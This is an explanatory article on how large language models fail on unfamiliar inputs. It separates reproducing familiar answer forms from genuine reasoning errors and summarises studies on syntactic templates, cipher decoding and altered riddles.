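# How Large Language Models Fail on Unfamiliar Inputs: Stylistic Replication and Reasoning Errors

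## What a shifted input is, and the two kinds of failure

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process until the answer is complete. It produces recipes, legal summaries and proofs in the same way. Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a survey of more than 300 papers, that engineers programmed rules of inference into older symbolic systems but don't do so with these models. Any reasoning the models show comes from predicting text on a large scale.

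Models learn their probabilities in stages. In pretraining, a developer trains the network to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. Most developers then train the model further by rewarding its answers based on human ratings or automatic checks. The mix of texts and tasks across all these stages is the model's training distribution.

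A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. At first users had to ask for these steps with a phrase such as "think step by step", but newer reasoning models write long chains without being asked. Each step affects what follows because it becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next token. Later steps can therefore build on earlier results, including mistaken ones. Anand and colleagues warn that the steps may also be a justification the model produces after the fact, so a written chain is evidence of how the model reached its answer, but not a record of it.

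### Shift in wording, task and length

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in testing or use. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) studies shifts under controlled conditions, using small models trained from scratch, and classifies them by format, task and length. A format shift puts a question in unfamiliar wording or layout without changing its content, such as a sum inside a limerick or an exam question full of typing errors. A task shift requires the model to do something its training did not cover, which may be as modest as combining two operations it has only seen separately. A length shift involves text longer than the training examples or a solution that needs more steps.

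Zhao and colleagues measure the size of a shift by the total variation distance, TV(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)|, where P is the training distribution, Q is the test distribution, and the supremum runs over all sets A of possible texts. The distance is the largest difference between the shares of training texts and test texts that fall in the same set. If 3% of training problems and 40% of test problems are longer than 200 words, the distance is at least 0.37. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

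An older scheme, from *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), classifies shifts by what changes. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the relation between inputs and correct outputs, p(y|x), stays the same. Rewording or lengthening a sum is an example, because the rules of arithmetic don't change. In label shift, the inputs stay the same but the correct outputs change. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. In full shift, both p(x) and p(y|x) change.

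A modern model also has more than one training distribution, because it is trained in stages on different data. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, call an input out of distribution for a stage when it is unlikely under that stage's data. Their example is a coding instruction in an unusual format, which may be likely under the pretraining text but unlikely under the instruction data. If the model gets it wrong, the problem is in following the instruction, and its knowledge of coding may be intact.

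### Why shift is usually an inference

All of these definitions require knowing the training distribution, and for commercial models nobody outside the company does. In December 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reported that developers' average transparency score had fallen from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, with training data among the things they disclosed least. Releasing a model's weights does not solve the problem. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta have all released open-weight models, but the index's website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford Center for Research on Foundation Models, 2025), ranks them in the bottom half.

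European law may make it slightly easier to find out what a model was trained on. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce rules that require providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In March, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, had found no such summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI, while four of the five summaries they could review, mostly from open-source teams, met the standard. Even a good summary can show that a model trained on textbooks and web forums, but will rarely settle whether they contained a particular puzzle in a particular wording.

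So researchers mostly assume a shift. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* uses the category "assumed shift" for studies that don't check whether training and test data differ, often because the data is unavailable. The assumption can be reasonable. A question that a researcher wrote last week is unlikely to have been in last year's training data, and a model whose score drops sharply after a rewording was probably relying on the old wording. But if the drop in score is the only evidence that the input was unfamiliar, it is circular to also use it as evidence that unfamiliarity causes drops in score.

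Researchers can avoid this problem by training their own model. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses TinyStories, a collection of stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain almost no typos. The paper splits the text into single characters, so that a misspelling cannot change how the text divides into tokens, and then adds one typo each to a chosen fraction of the words. The kind of shift is therefore known, and its size can be adjusted. However, a small model trained on simple stories may behave differently from a commercial one.

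Even full access to the training data would not solve the whole problem. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) separate the shift a model can observe from the shift it cannot. Some unobservable differences are outside the text, such as who wrote or labelled it. Others would be clear to any human reader but are lost when the model converts the text into its internal numerical representation. The standard corrections reweight the training examples to resemble the new inputs, but only on features that the representation keeps.

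Lin and colleagues show that missing information can cause a squared error of at most ρ²C_Y²C_D²σ²ν² in the corrected estimate of the model's loss. The last two factors come from the data: σ² measures how badly the representation predicts the model's losses, and ν² measures how heavily the training examples need reweighting. The other three describe how much the missing information would add to predicting the losses (C_Y), how much it would add to the reweighting (C_D), and how strongly those two contributions are correlated (ρ). Analysts can't compute these three directly from the data, so they have to set plausible ranges by comparison with features they do observe. An analyst who ignores them may well overestimate the model's performance on new inputs.

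### Stylistic replication and reasoning errors

When a model fails on an unfamiliar input, an outside reader can see the question, the answer and perhaps the written steps. This section defines both kinds of failure using only that evidence.

Stylistic replication is output that keeps the form of familiar text, or of the prompt, when that form does not fit the input. The form can be a phrasing, a template, a length or a whole stock solution. The result is often a sound answer to a different question. Repeating a familiar form is fine when it fits, as when a model gives the standard solution to a standard problem.

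A reasoning error is a step in the model's working that does not follow from the question and the earlier steps, or that contains a miscalculation. The output still addresses the right question, and a reader can usually point to the line where the error occurs.

This example is constructed, and its answers do not come from an actual model. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The correct answer is 5 cents, because if the ball costs b dollars, the bat costs b + 1.00, so 2b + 1.00 = 1.10 and b = 0.05. The tempting wrong answer is 10 cents. If we delete "more than the ball", the bat costs $1.00, and 10 cents becomes the correct answer, found by one subtraction.

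If a model answers the new version with "5 cents" and sets out the usual algebra, the answer is stylistic replication, because the algebra is correct for the old puzzle but depends on a clause that is no longer there. If the model instead writes "1.10 minus 1.00 is 0.01, so the ball costs 1 cent", it has made a reasoning error, because it uses the right operation but subtracts incorrectly.

Strictly by the definition, "5 cents" is also a reasoning error, since the equation does not follow from the question on the page. It gets a separate label because its working is consistent from start to finish and matches, line for line, the solution to another question that readers can identify, whereas the wrong subtraction matches no particular solution.

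Some outputs fit both labels. A model might write that the bat costs $1.00, so the ball costs 1.10 − 1.00 = 0.10, then add that this is the famous trick question and the intuitive answer is wrong, and finish with 5 cents. The subtraction had already answered the question correctly. The final answer is a reasoning error because it does not follow from the subtraction, and a replication because it is the stock solution. It seems best to record both labels, because together they show where the working went wrong and where the wrong answer came from.

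Answers given without working are harder to judge. "5 cents" is probably replication, because that answer is so famous, but a reasoning error could also produce it. "10 cents" is correct for the new version but proves little by itself, since a model that gives it to both versions has fallen for the trap in the original and got the new question right by luck. Researchers therefore often pose both versions as a minimal pair, two questions that differ by one small edit that changes the correct answer.

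Lin and colleagues' distinction suggests one way the model could arrive at "5 cents". The four missing words are obvious to a person, but if the model represents the two versions of the puzzle almost identically, the edit will have little effect on the rest of the computation. This is a conjecture, since Lin and colleagues did not study such puzzles.

### Other ways to sort the errors

The pair is a working distinction, useful for reading individual outputs. The field has no settled taxonomy, and the surveys cut it up quite differently. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, define a reasoning failure as a response that diverges significantly from "expected logical coherence, contextual relevance, or factual correctness". That is broad enough to take in both replication and reasoning errors. They then sort failures on two axes:

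| Axis | Categories |
|---|---|
| Type of reasoning | Informal (intuitive and social judgement); formal (logic, mathematics, code); embodied (the physical world) |
| Type of failure | Fundamental (built into how the models work, with effects across many tasks); application-specific limitation; robustness problem |

The table includes the last category because failure is not always obvious. A model may do badly on a task, or it may score well and then make mistakes when someone reorders the answer options or changes a character's name.

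Under this scheme, the faulty subtraction in the constructed answers is a fundamental failure in formal reasoning, grouped with arithmetic. The stock "5 cents" could count as a failure of informal reasoning, where Song and colleagues discuss weak inhibitory control, a limited capacity to suppress a default response. They describe models as "often sticking to previously learned patterns even when contexts shift". It could also count as a robustness problem in formal reasoning, alongside the tests that slightly alter a maths problem. Because the scheme groups failures by the kind of task and by how widely a weakness spreads, it is more useful for mapping the literature than for deciding what went wrong in one answer. Much of the survey's evidence concerns models from GPT-3 to o3-mini, so its categories probably hold up better today than its conclusions about what models cannot do.

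Anand and colleagues organise their survey around nine kinds of reasoning, from mathematical to tool-using, and list recurring failures across them. These include poor generalisation beyond the training distribution, brittle multi-step inference and spurious rationales. By the definitions above, the first concerns when a model fails and the other two concern what goes wrong in its answer, so a single bad output could easily fall under all three.

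Unfamiliarity is also only one reason models get things wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a well-fitted pretrained model will make errors even if its training data contains none and its prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. Arbitrary facts are the clearest case. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because it has no pattern to work them out from. A wrong birthday is not a reasoning error, because it involves no reasoning step, and it is usually not a replication, because the model has not borrowed a form that doesn't fit.

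Their other causes include models that fit a concept poorly, problems that are too hard for any computer, falsehoods in the training text, and distribution shift. They discuss shift only briefly, using the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. They suggest that this question may be unlikely in the training data and may mislead certain models. It is an odd choice, since the riddle is old and versions of it must be common on the web. The version with a pound of each may be rarer than some variant with unequal weights, but that is a guess without the data, so the example assumes a shift rather than showing one.

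In 2025, when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter in its chain of thought and reliably found one. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the question was about equally unfamiliar to both, so V3's errors probably came mostly from its being a weaker model rather than from the unfamiliar question.

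## Answering from the grammar of a question

A model can give the usual answer to a famous puzzle because the wording is familiar. Grammar is a much looser cue, but it can have the same effect. Questions on one subject tend to share a sentence pattern, and a model that has learned to link the pattern with the subject may rely on the pattern to answer even when the words mean something else.

Training strengthens whatever helps the network predict the next token, including spurious correlations, which are cues that accompany the right answer only by coincidence. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a language model fine-tuned to tell code from prose using only Spanish code and English prose. When given Spanish prose and English code, the model sorted them by language, a rule that fit every training example as well as the intended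 one.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, looked for the same fault in how models respond to grammar. They study syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" follows the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. If a model's training data contains many questions about countries with that structure, the template becomes evidence that the answer is a country, and "Paris" is enough to identify which one. The model can then answer "France" while making little use of the words "where" and "located".

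The paper represents each training example by its domain (d), its template (t) and its entities (e), here Paris and France. A template is spuriously predictive of a domain when its frequency within that domain, P(t | d), is much higher than its frequency in the whole dataset, P(t). Suppose 60% of geography questions follow a template that only 4% of all questions follow. By Bayes' rule, a question with that template is 15 times as likely to be about geography as a question drawn at random. If geography makes up 5% of the data, three quarters of the questions with that template are about geography.

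### Five versions of each prompt

To find out what a model is relying on, Shaib and colleagues put the same entities into five kinds of prompt.

| Condition | What the prompt keeps | Paris version |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Template and wording from training | Where is Paris located? |
| Synonym | Template and meaning | Whereabouts is Paris situated? |
| Antonym | Template, with opposed or clashing words | Where is Paris undefined? |
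| Disfluent | Template, with random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? |
| Paraphrase | Meaning, with a new template | Can you tell me where to find Paris? |

A model that relies on meaning should answer "France" to the exact, synonym and paraphrase prompts but not to the other two. A model that relies on the template should give that answer whenever the template is present, and may not give it for the paraphrase.

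The researchers also run each condition in two settings. In the in-domain setting, the entities appear in the template that was paired with their subject during training. In the cross-domain setting, they appear in a template from another subject. For example, Paris and France might appear in a sentence pattern the model has seen only with book genres.

Before they diagnose reliance on grammar, Shaib and colleagues require high accuracy on the prompts that keep the meaning and a large gap between the in-domain and cross-domain results. They measure the gap with a quantity they call risk:

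R(d) = E[ E M(e | p⁻) + E M(e | p⁺) ]

M(e | p) is the probability the model gives to the expected entity after prompt p. The inner averages run over prompts that break the meaning (p⁻) and prompts that keep it (p⁺), and the outer average runs over the examples in domain d. The name is a little confusing, since a higher value means the model gives the expected answer more often. The paper describes both conditions as necessary, so a model might still meet them for some other reason.

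### What the fine-tuned models learned

In their main experiment, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, in sizes of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples built from facts in Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a person's occupation or a city's country, had its own template. The sentences were deliberately vague, so that only the grammar would indicate the topic. For example, the model had to complete "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" with "France".

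The instruction-tuned 13B model produced these accuracies:

| Condition | In-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.50 |

If we use these accuracies in place of probabilities, R is about 1.47 in-domain and 0.81 cross-domain. The smaller models also lost 0.4 to 0.5 in accuracy on exact prompts when the template changed, and the versions without instruction tuning did no better. Larger models did better on in-domain paraphrases, with accuracy rising from 0.53 at 1B to 0.84 at 13B.

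The paper cites the 0.93 on antonym prompts as evidence that grammar can override meaning, but some of those prompts are weak tests. One that begins "Common ignorance suggests" does reverse the original sentence, because it says that the first entity "rarely connects to" the second. Another, however, says that the first entity is "specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" the second. If Paris lacks a detachment from France, it is presumably attached to it, so "France" is a fair answer.

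The disfluent scores matter more, because "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is the example people quote most often from this work. Zewe's MIT News article, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, repeats it and reports that models often still answered correctly when the question was complete nonsense. In this experiment they usually didn't. In-domain accuracy on disfluent prompts was 0.24 for the 1B model, 0.22 for the 7B and 0.13 for the 13B. These prompts keep the template exactly, so they should have scored about as well as the exact prompts if the sequence of parts of speech were enough to produce the answer. The models seem to have learned to recognise a kind of fluent sentence, with grammar as only part of the cue.

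The cross-domain errors can also be read in more than one way. After "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding", the 7B model wrote "province" where the researchers expected "Spain". In training, that template had been paired with facts about what type of thing something is, so this could be stylistic replication, with the model completing the familiar sentence and losing the fact. But "province" is also a sensible way to finish the sentence. The wording doesn't specify which fact to give, and apart from the entity's name, the grammar was the only guide the training data offered. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to depend on grammar and lose accuracy when the grammar changes. It is weaker evidence about ordinary questions, which usually contain better cues.

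### GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick

Shaib and colleagues then tested finished models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick. They took templates from FlanV2, a collection of instruction data made by slotting examples into fixed wordings. In the Sentiment140 task, the model labels a tweet as positive, negative or neutral. In e-SNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. These are the accuracies, in-domain first and cross-domain second:

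| Model and task | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Sentiment140 | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, e-SNLI | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.89 → 0.72 | 0.89 → 0.74 | 0.33 → 0.21 |
| Llama-4-Maverick, Sentiment140 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.22 | 0.83 → 0.56 | 0.50 → 0.67 |
| Llama-4-Maverick, e-SNLI | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.53 → 0.53 | 0.60 → 0.56 | 0.72 → 0.73 |

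GPT-4o's scores fell in seven of the eight comparisons, and the paper concludes that large commercial models also rely on grammar. The way the templates were sorted weakens that conclusion. The researchers could not see which templates were in each model's training data, so they sorted them by the model's own results on the exact prompts. For each example, they counted templates that led to a correct answer as in-domain and the rest as cross-domain. A synonym prompt is nearly a copy of an exact prompt, so the model will tend to do worse on it with templates that have already failed, whatever the cause of the failure, and the method itself therefore produces some of the gap.

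GPT-4o's e-SNLI results are also strange. It scored 0.89 on nonsense instructions and 0.44 on sensible synonyms, but a model relying on the template should do about equally well on both.

The individual answers are more persuasive. One prompt in the sentiment task asked "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?" about a cheerful tweet, and GPT-4o-mini, the smaller version of GPT-4o, answered "positive", which would be correct without the word "not". This is a clear example of stylistic replication, though the question's similarity to a familiar one is enough to explain the error, even if its sequence of parts of speech was unfamiliar.

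Shaib and colleagues argue convincingly that the fine-tuned OLMo-2 models had not simply memorised pairs such as Paris and France. A model that had only memorised its entities would produce the same pairs whatever the template, so it would score well both in-domain and cross-domain, and these models did not. They do diagnose memorisation in Llama-4-Maverick on e-SNLI, where the scores barely change between settings. But a model that solved the task from the two sentences, and depended little on the instruction, would also produce flat scores.

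Shaib and colleagues call their findings on GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick speculative because they cannot confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. They could confirm that training only for OLMo-2-7B, whose accuracy on sentiment synonyms fell from 0.85 to 0.48. They tested no reasoning models.

### The pull of a likely answer

The form of the answer can mislead a model as well as the form of the question. *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and four other models on tasks with one right answer. One task was decoding rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?". It decoded 13% correctly when the answer was an unlikely sentence, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?", even though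 the letter shifts are the same in both cases.

McCoy and colleagues explain the gap with Bayes' rule. A model that outputs the most probable text given an input is in effect maximising P(input | output) × P(output). In a cipher, only one output fits the input, so the first factor should be zero for every other candidate and the second should make no difference. But the model's estimates are imprecise, so the first factor stays above zero for several candidates. The second factor, how likely the text is in general, then influences which one the model outputs.

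In one test, the correct answer contained the phrase "their names were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's reading of the letters favours "chanted" by nine to one, but that "changed" is 20 times as likely in that sentence. Multiplying these gives 9 for "chanted" and 20 for "changed", so the model writes the wrong word. In tests of this kind, GPT-4 produced the more familiar sentence more often than the correct one.

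The effect is stronger when the task is rare. On shift ciphers, GPT-4 scored at least 50% for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the most common ones on the web, and below 3% for all others. Given a message about a university professor encoded with a shift of 10, it answered with Hamlet's "To be or not to be". This is a nearly pure case of stylistic replication, since the answer keeps nothing from the input.

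Having the model write out its steps didn't remove the problem. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4 decode single words letter by letter. Its accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how likely the answer was. In an example they give, the steps correctly produce S, T, A and Z, but the model then writes "STAY".

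They also counted how often the final answer departed from the steps. For 100 unlikely words with a shift of 4, GPT-4's steps had every letter right in 21 cases, but its final answer was wrong in 14 of those. With likely words, the same tendency mostly helped. The steps contained a mistake in 74 of 100 cases, but the final answer was still right in 34 of those. An answer of "STAY" after S, T, A, Z fits both labels, because it does not follow from the steps and it replaces an odd string with a familiar word.

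### Reasoning models and later tests

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tasks with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Its accuracy on the cipher was 92% for the most likely answers and 47% for the least likely. That is a large improvement on GPT-4, whose accuracy differed by a factor of nearly four between the two, but o1-preview was still more accurate when the answer was likely. It also used more thinking tokens (the hidden steps before its answer) when the answer was unlikely.

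The gap between common and rare tasks shrank much further. o1-preview scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letter of each word and 99.9% on the much less common task of using the second letter. The gap reappeared only on harder problems, such as sorting words that all begin with "i" into reverse alphabetical order.

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, independently found a similar pattern. They gave GPT-4o 25 English texts and 25 texts of nonsense words, all encoded with a Caesar cipher, and told it the shift. With a shift of 3, it decoded all of the English and 28% of the nonsense. They suspect that GPT-4o had memorised how common English words look at that shift. Memorisation is less plausible at a shift of 6, which is rarer on the web, but GPT-4o still decoded 80% of the English and only 40% of the nonsense. Some bias towards real words probably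 remains, although 25 texts per group is a small sample.

In the same study, the reasoning model QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen family, repeatedly questioned its decoded text in its written steps because the text was not English, and it often ran out of tokens before answering. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, also questioned its decoded text on the one nonsense message that Musawi and Lu could test, but still decoded the message correctly. A preference for likely text can therefore delay a reasoning model's answer or prevent it, even when the model's working is right.

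In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) isolate the preference by giving small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asking which shift had produced them. A random string gives no evidence for one shift over another, so a model with no preference should treat all 26 alike. They model each response as y = u + δ + noise, where y is the model's log-odds for the different shifts, δ is the evidence in the prompt and u is the model's standing preference. Because δ is the same for every shift here, any consistent pattern in y comes from u. All three models favoured some shifts over others, though not the same ones. This supports the step in the Bayesian argument on which the accuracy tests depend, but it doesn't repeat those tests.

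None of these studies tested a reasoning model released after early 2025. The effect on simple ciphers is probably smaller in current models, judging by the change from GPT-4 to o1-preview, but these results can't show whether it has disappeared.

### What reduces the effect

For tasks with a fixed procedure, the most reliable remedy is to let the model run code. Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o to write a Python function for the cipher and then state the answer. Every function worked on both English and nonsense when they ran it, but GPT-4o's stated answers were no better than before because it was still producing them by predicting text. McCoy and colleagues also report that, in informal trials, a version of GPT-4 that could run code did much better on their tasks.

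Changing the form of the intermediate steps can also help. When Prabhakar and colleagues replaced the letters with numbers and kept the same arithmetic, GPT-4's accuracy was nearly perfect. A list of numbers doesn't look like a misspelt word, although some of the gain may come from not having to convert letters into positions. Larger models and step-by-step prompts raised accuracy in these studies but did not flatten the slope. Musawi and Lu put 50 worked examples in the prompt, which made almost no difference.

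To weaken the link between grammar and subject, Shaib and colleagues recommend training data with more varied syntax within each subject area. By their definition, a template stops predicting a domain when P(t | d) falls to about P(t), which means that geography questions come in many patterns and that each pattern also appears with other subjects. Adding new templates to the dataset as a whole would not achieve this if each one still belonged to a single subject. The proposal is sensible, but Zewe reports that the researchers had not tried any mitigation and planned to study this one next.

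## Giving the stock answer to a changed question

A model that answers "5 cents" to the altered bat-and-ball puzzle gives the answer to the famous original, even though one fact has changed. Researchers often call this recitation, and several groups have measured how often models do it. Here the model reuses a complete solution, whereas the grammar cues in the previous section pointed only to a subject.

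In an old riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, and the listener has to explain how. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. If the riddle is changed so that he leaves on Monday, there is no contradiction to explain, because three days after Friday is Monday. A model that still brings up the horse is repeating the old answer. The horse could still be named Friday, but the name is no longer needed to explain the dates.

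### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) put this kind of question to nine models and 100 people in *The Riddle Riddle*. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to make a twin with a plain answer. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. In its twin, he leaves on Monday. In another riddle, a horse on a 5-metre rope reaches food 15 metres away because the other end of the rope is loose. In its twin, the rope is tied to a post and the food is 3 metres away, so the horse can walk to it.

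Each model answered all 60 questions ten times, each time in a fresh conversation, and had to give one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. People from Princeton University's participant pool each got three riddles and three altered riddles, and wrote their answers on paper with no time limit. Another language model graded the models' answers, and its grades agreed closely with a person's on a sample of 240 answers.

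| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The graders also recorded whether each answer relied on a trick or took the question at face value. Models gave trick answers to 49.7% of the altered riddles, and people to 11.6%. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% were trick answers to questions that had no trick. People tended to make the opposite mistake of reading a real riddle literally, but this accounted for only 57.6% of their errors on real riddles.

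The 90.8% covers any trick answer, old or new. A model could get there by recalling the horse or by making up a fresh pun, so the figure shows that models gave the kind of answer riddles usually have, but not yet that they remembered a particular one. That habit is fairly reasonable, since a short question ending in "How is that possible?" usually does have a trick, though the people who saw the same cue mostly avoided the mistake. Fascendini and colleagues grant that the habit may be statistically sound, but reply that the models still failed to check whether this question needed a trick.

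Some of the altered riddles have more than one good answer. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only one answer per question, but found this too strict during grading and used a longer list of accepted answers for their main results. For the altered cowboy riddle, that list includes the horse named Sunday, so the answer that illustrates recitation counts as correct. Judging by their figures, about 5% of the models' answers to altered riddles were trick answers that the graders accepted.

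The list of accepted answers is still narrow in places. One altered riddle asks when Christmas ends, and only 25 December counts, although many churches keep the season into January. Another asks "Can you spell that without any T's?" The supposedly literal answer is no, because the word "that" contains a T, but this relies on the original riddle's wordplay. These items are a minority, and the models did worse on altered riddles under both strict and lenient grading, so the narrow answers probably don't explain the 34-point gap.

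### Memory of the original

If recitation comes from memory, models should fail most often on the twins of riddles they remember best. To measure memory, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. In a pilot, 20% was often too little to identify the riddle, while 60% left mainly the closing question, which a model can guess from knowing how riddles usually end. They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shared with the original. All nine models almost perfectly completed the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears" (the answer is an echo).

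Stronger recall of a riddle was associated with better answers to it and worse answers to its altered version. For each standard deviation of extra recall, the odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 1.43 on the original and fell by a factor of 0.76 on the altered version. A model with an even chance on both would, with one standard deviation more recall, have about a 59% chance on the original and a 43% chance on the altered version. This is hard to explain if the models were working out each answer, because knowing the original well shouldn't make an easier question harder. The result is still a correlation, since nobody removed a riddle from a model's training data to test the effect.

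The results are less straightforward when broken down by model. The second column gives the share of the 30 riddles that each model continued nearly word for word.

| Model | Riddles recalled | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
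| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Of the nine models, the three that remembered the fewest riddles all scored above 50% on the altered versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only other model to do so, although it remembered as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 51 points lower. Remembering a riddle makes the stock answer available, but something else determines whether the model gives it.

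In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made 97 well-known puzzles trivial with small edits. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to decide whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and the proof takes some work. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they can, because the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. Keeping this easy problem but changing its setting is another way to isolate memory.

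For 64 of the trivial puzzles, the researchers also wrote a version with the same logic but an unfamiliar story, such as football fans who change teams when they meet. Every model they tested did better on these versions. GPT-4o's score rose from 33% to 52%, and the score of o3, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, rose from 75% to 80%. Some of the errors therefore came from the resemblance to a famous puzzle. The rest must have another cause, since GPT-4o still got almost half of the rewritten puzzles wrong, even though they were supposed to be obvious.

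A model can also reach a correct answer while reciting the original solution. On the chameleon puzzle, o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, gave the right answer through a wrong solution. It set up the invariant from the original proof, found that the invariant no longer ruled anything out, and concluded "yes" without mentioning that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off. Annotators found material left over from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 solutions, and six of those 38 still ended in a correct answer.

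### School problems with one condition changed

Ordinary arithmetic problems can test for this error without the trick answers that riddles invite. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language set of 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems, mostly at elementary-school level. Annotators had to change a condition so that the old method no longer worked, with as little rewording as possible. Changing only the numbers did not qualify. In one pair, two cars 300 km apart drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h and meet after about 2.3 hours (300/130). In the altered problem, they drive away from each other and never meet.

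The researchers ran each text problem five times per model and averaged the scores. The last column shows scores for prompts with an added warning, discussed below.

| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 26.6% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 80.0% | 25.1% | 29.2% |
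| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 77.3% | 26.8% | 35.4% |

On average, the models scored 52 points lower on the altered problems than on the originals. Yan and colleagues chose originals that leading models could already solve, which raises the starting score and makes the drop look larger. Still, no model reached 30% on the altered problems, which is very low for problems this simple.

Models did worst on problems with no solution. The set includes 32 of these among its text problems, such as finding the odd ball with an inaccurate balance. No leading model recognised more than 14% of them as unsolvable, and DeepSeek-R1 recognised 3%. Textbook problems nearly always have solutions, so a model that has learned the form of a textbook answer will tend to produce one even when the problem has no solution.

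The same failure appears on the image problems, many of which are built on optical illusions. GPT-4.5 scored 91% on the originals and 18% on the altered versions. Yan and colleagues noticed that the OpenAI models often named the famous illusion in their answers, while Claude models usually didn't and had much smaller drops in score. Recognising the illusion helped models answer the original but made them more likely to get the altered version wrong. Other researchers have built similar tests, including *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), which makes small changes to familiar puzzles.

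### Whether longer thinking helps

Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the models ran in a thinking mode, so their study can't show whether a model that works through a riddle before answering would notice the change. But they explicitly switched thinking off only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models on default settings. If Gemini 3.1 Pro does some reasoning by default, that could account for part of its lead.

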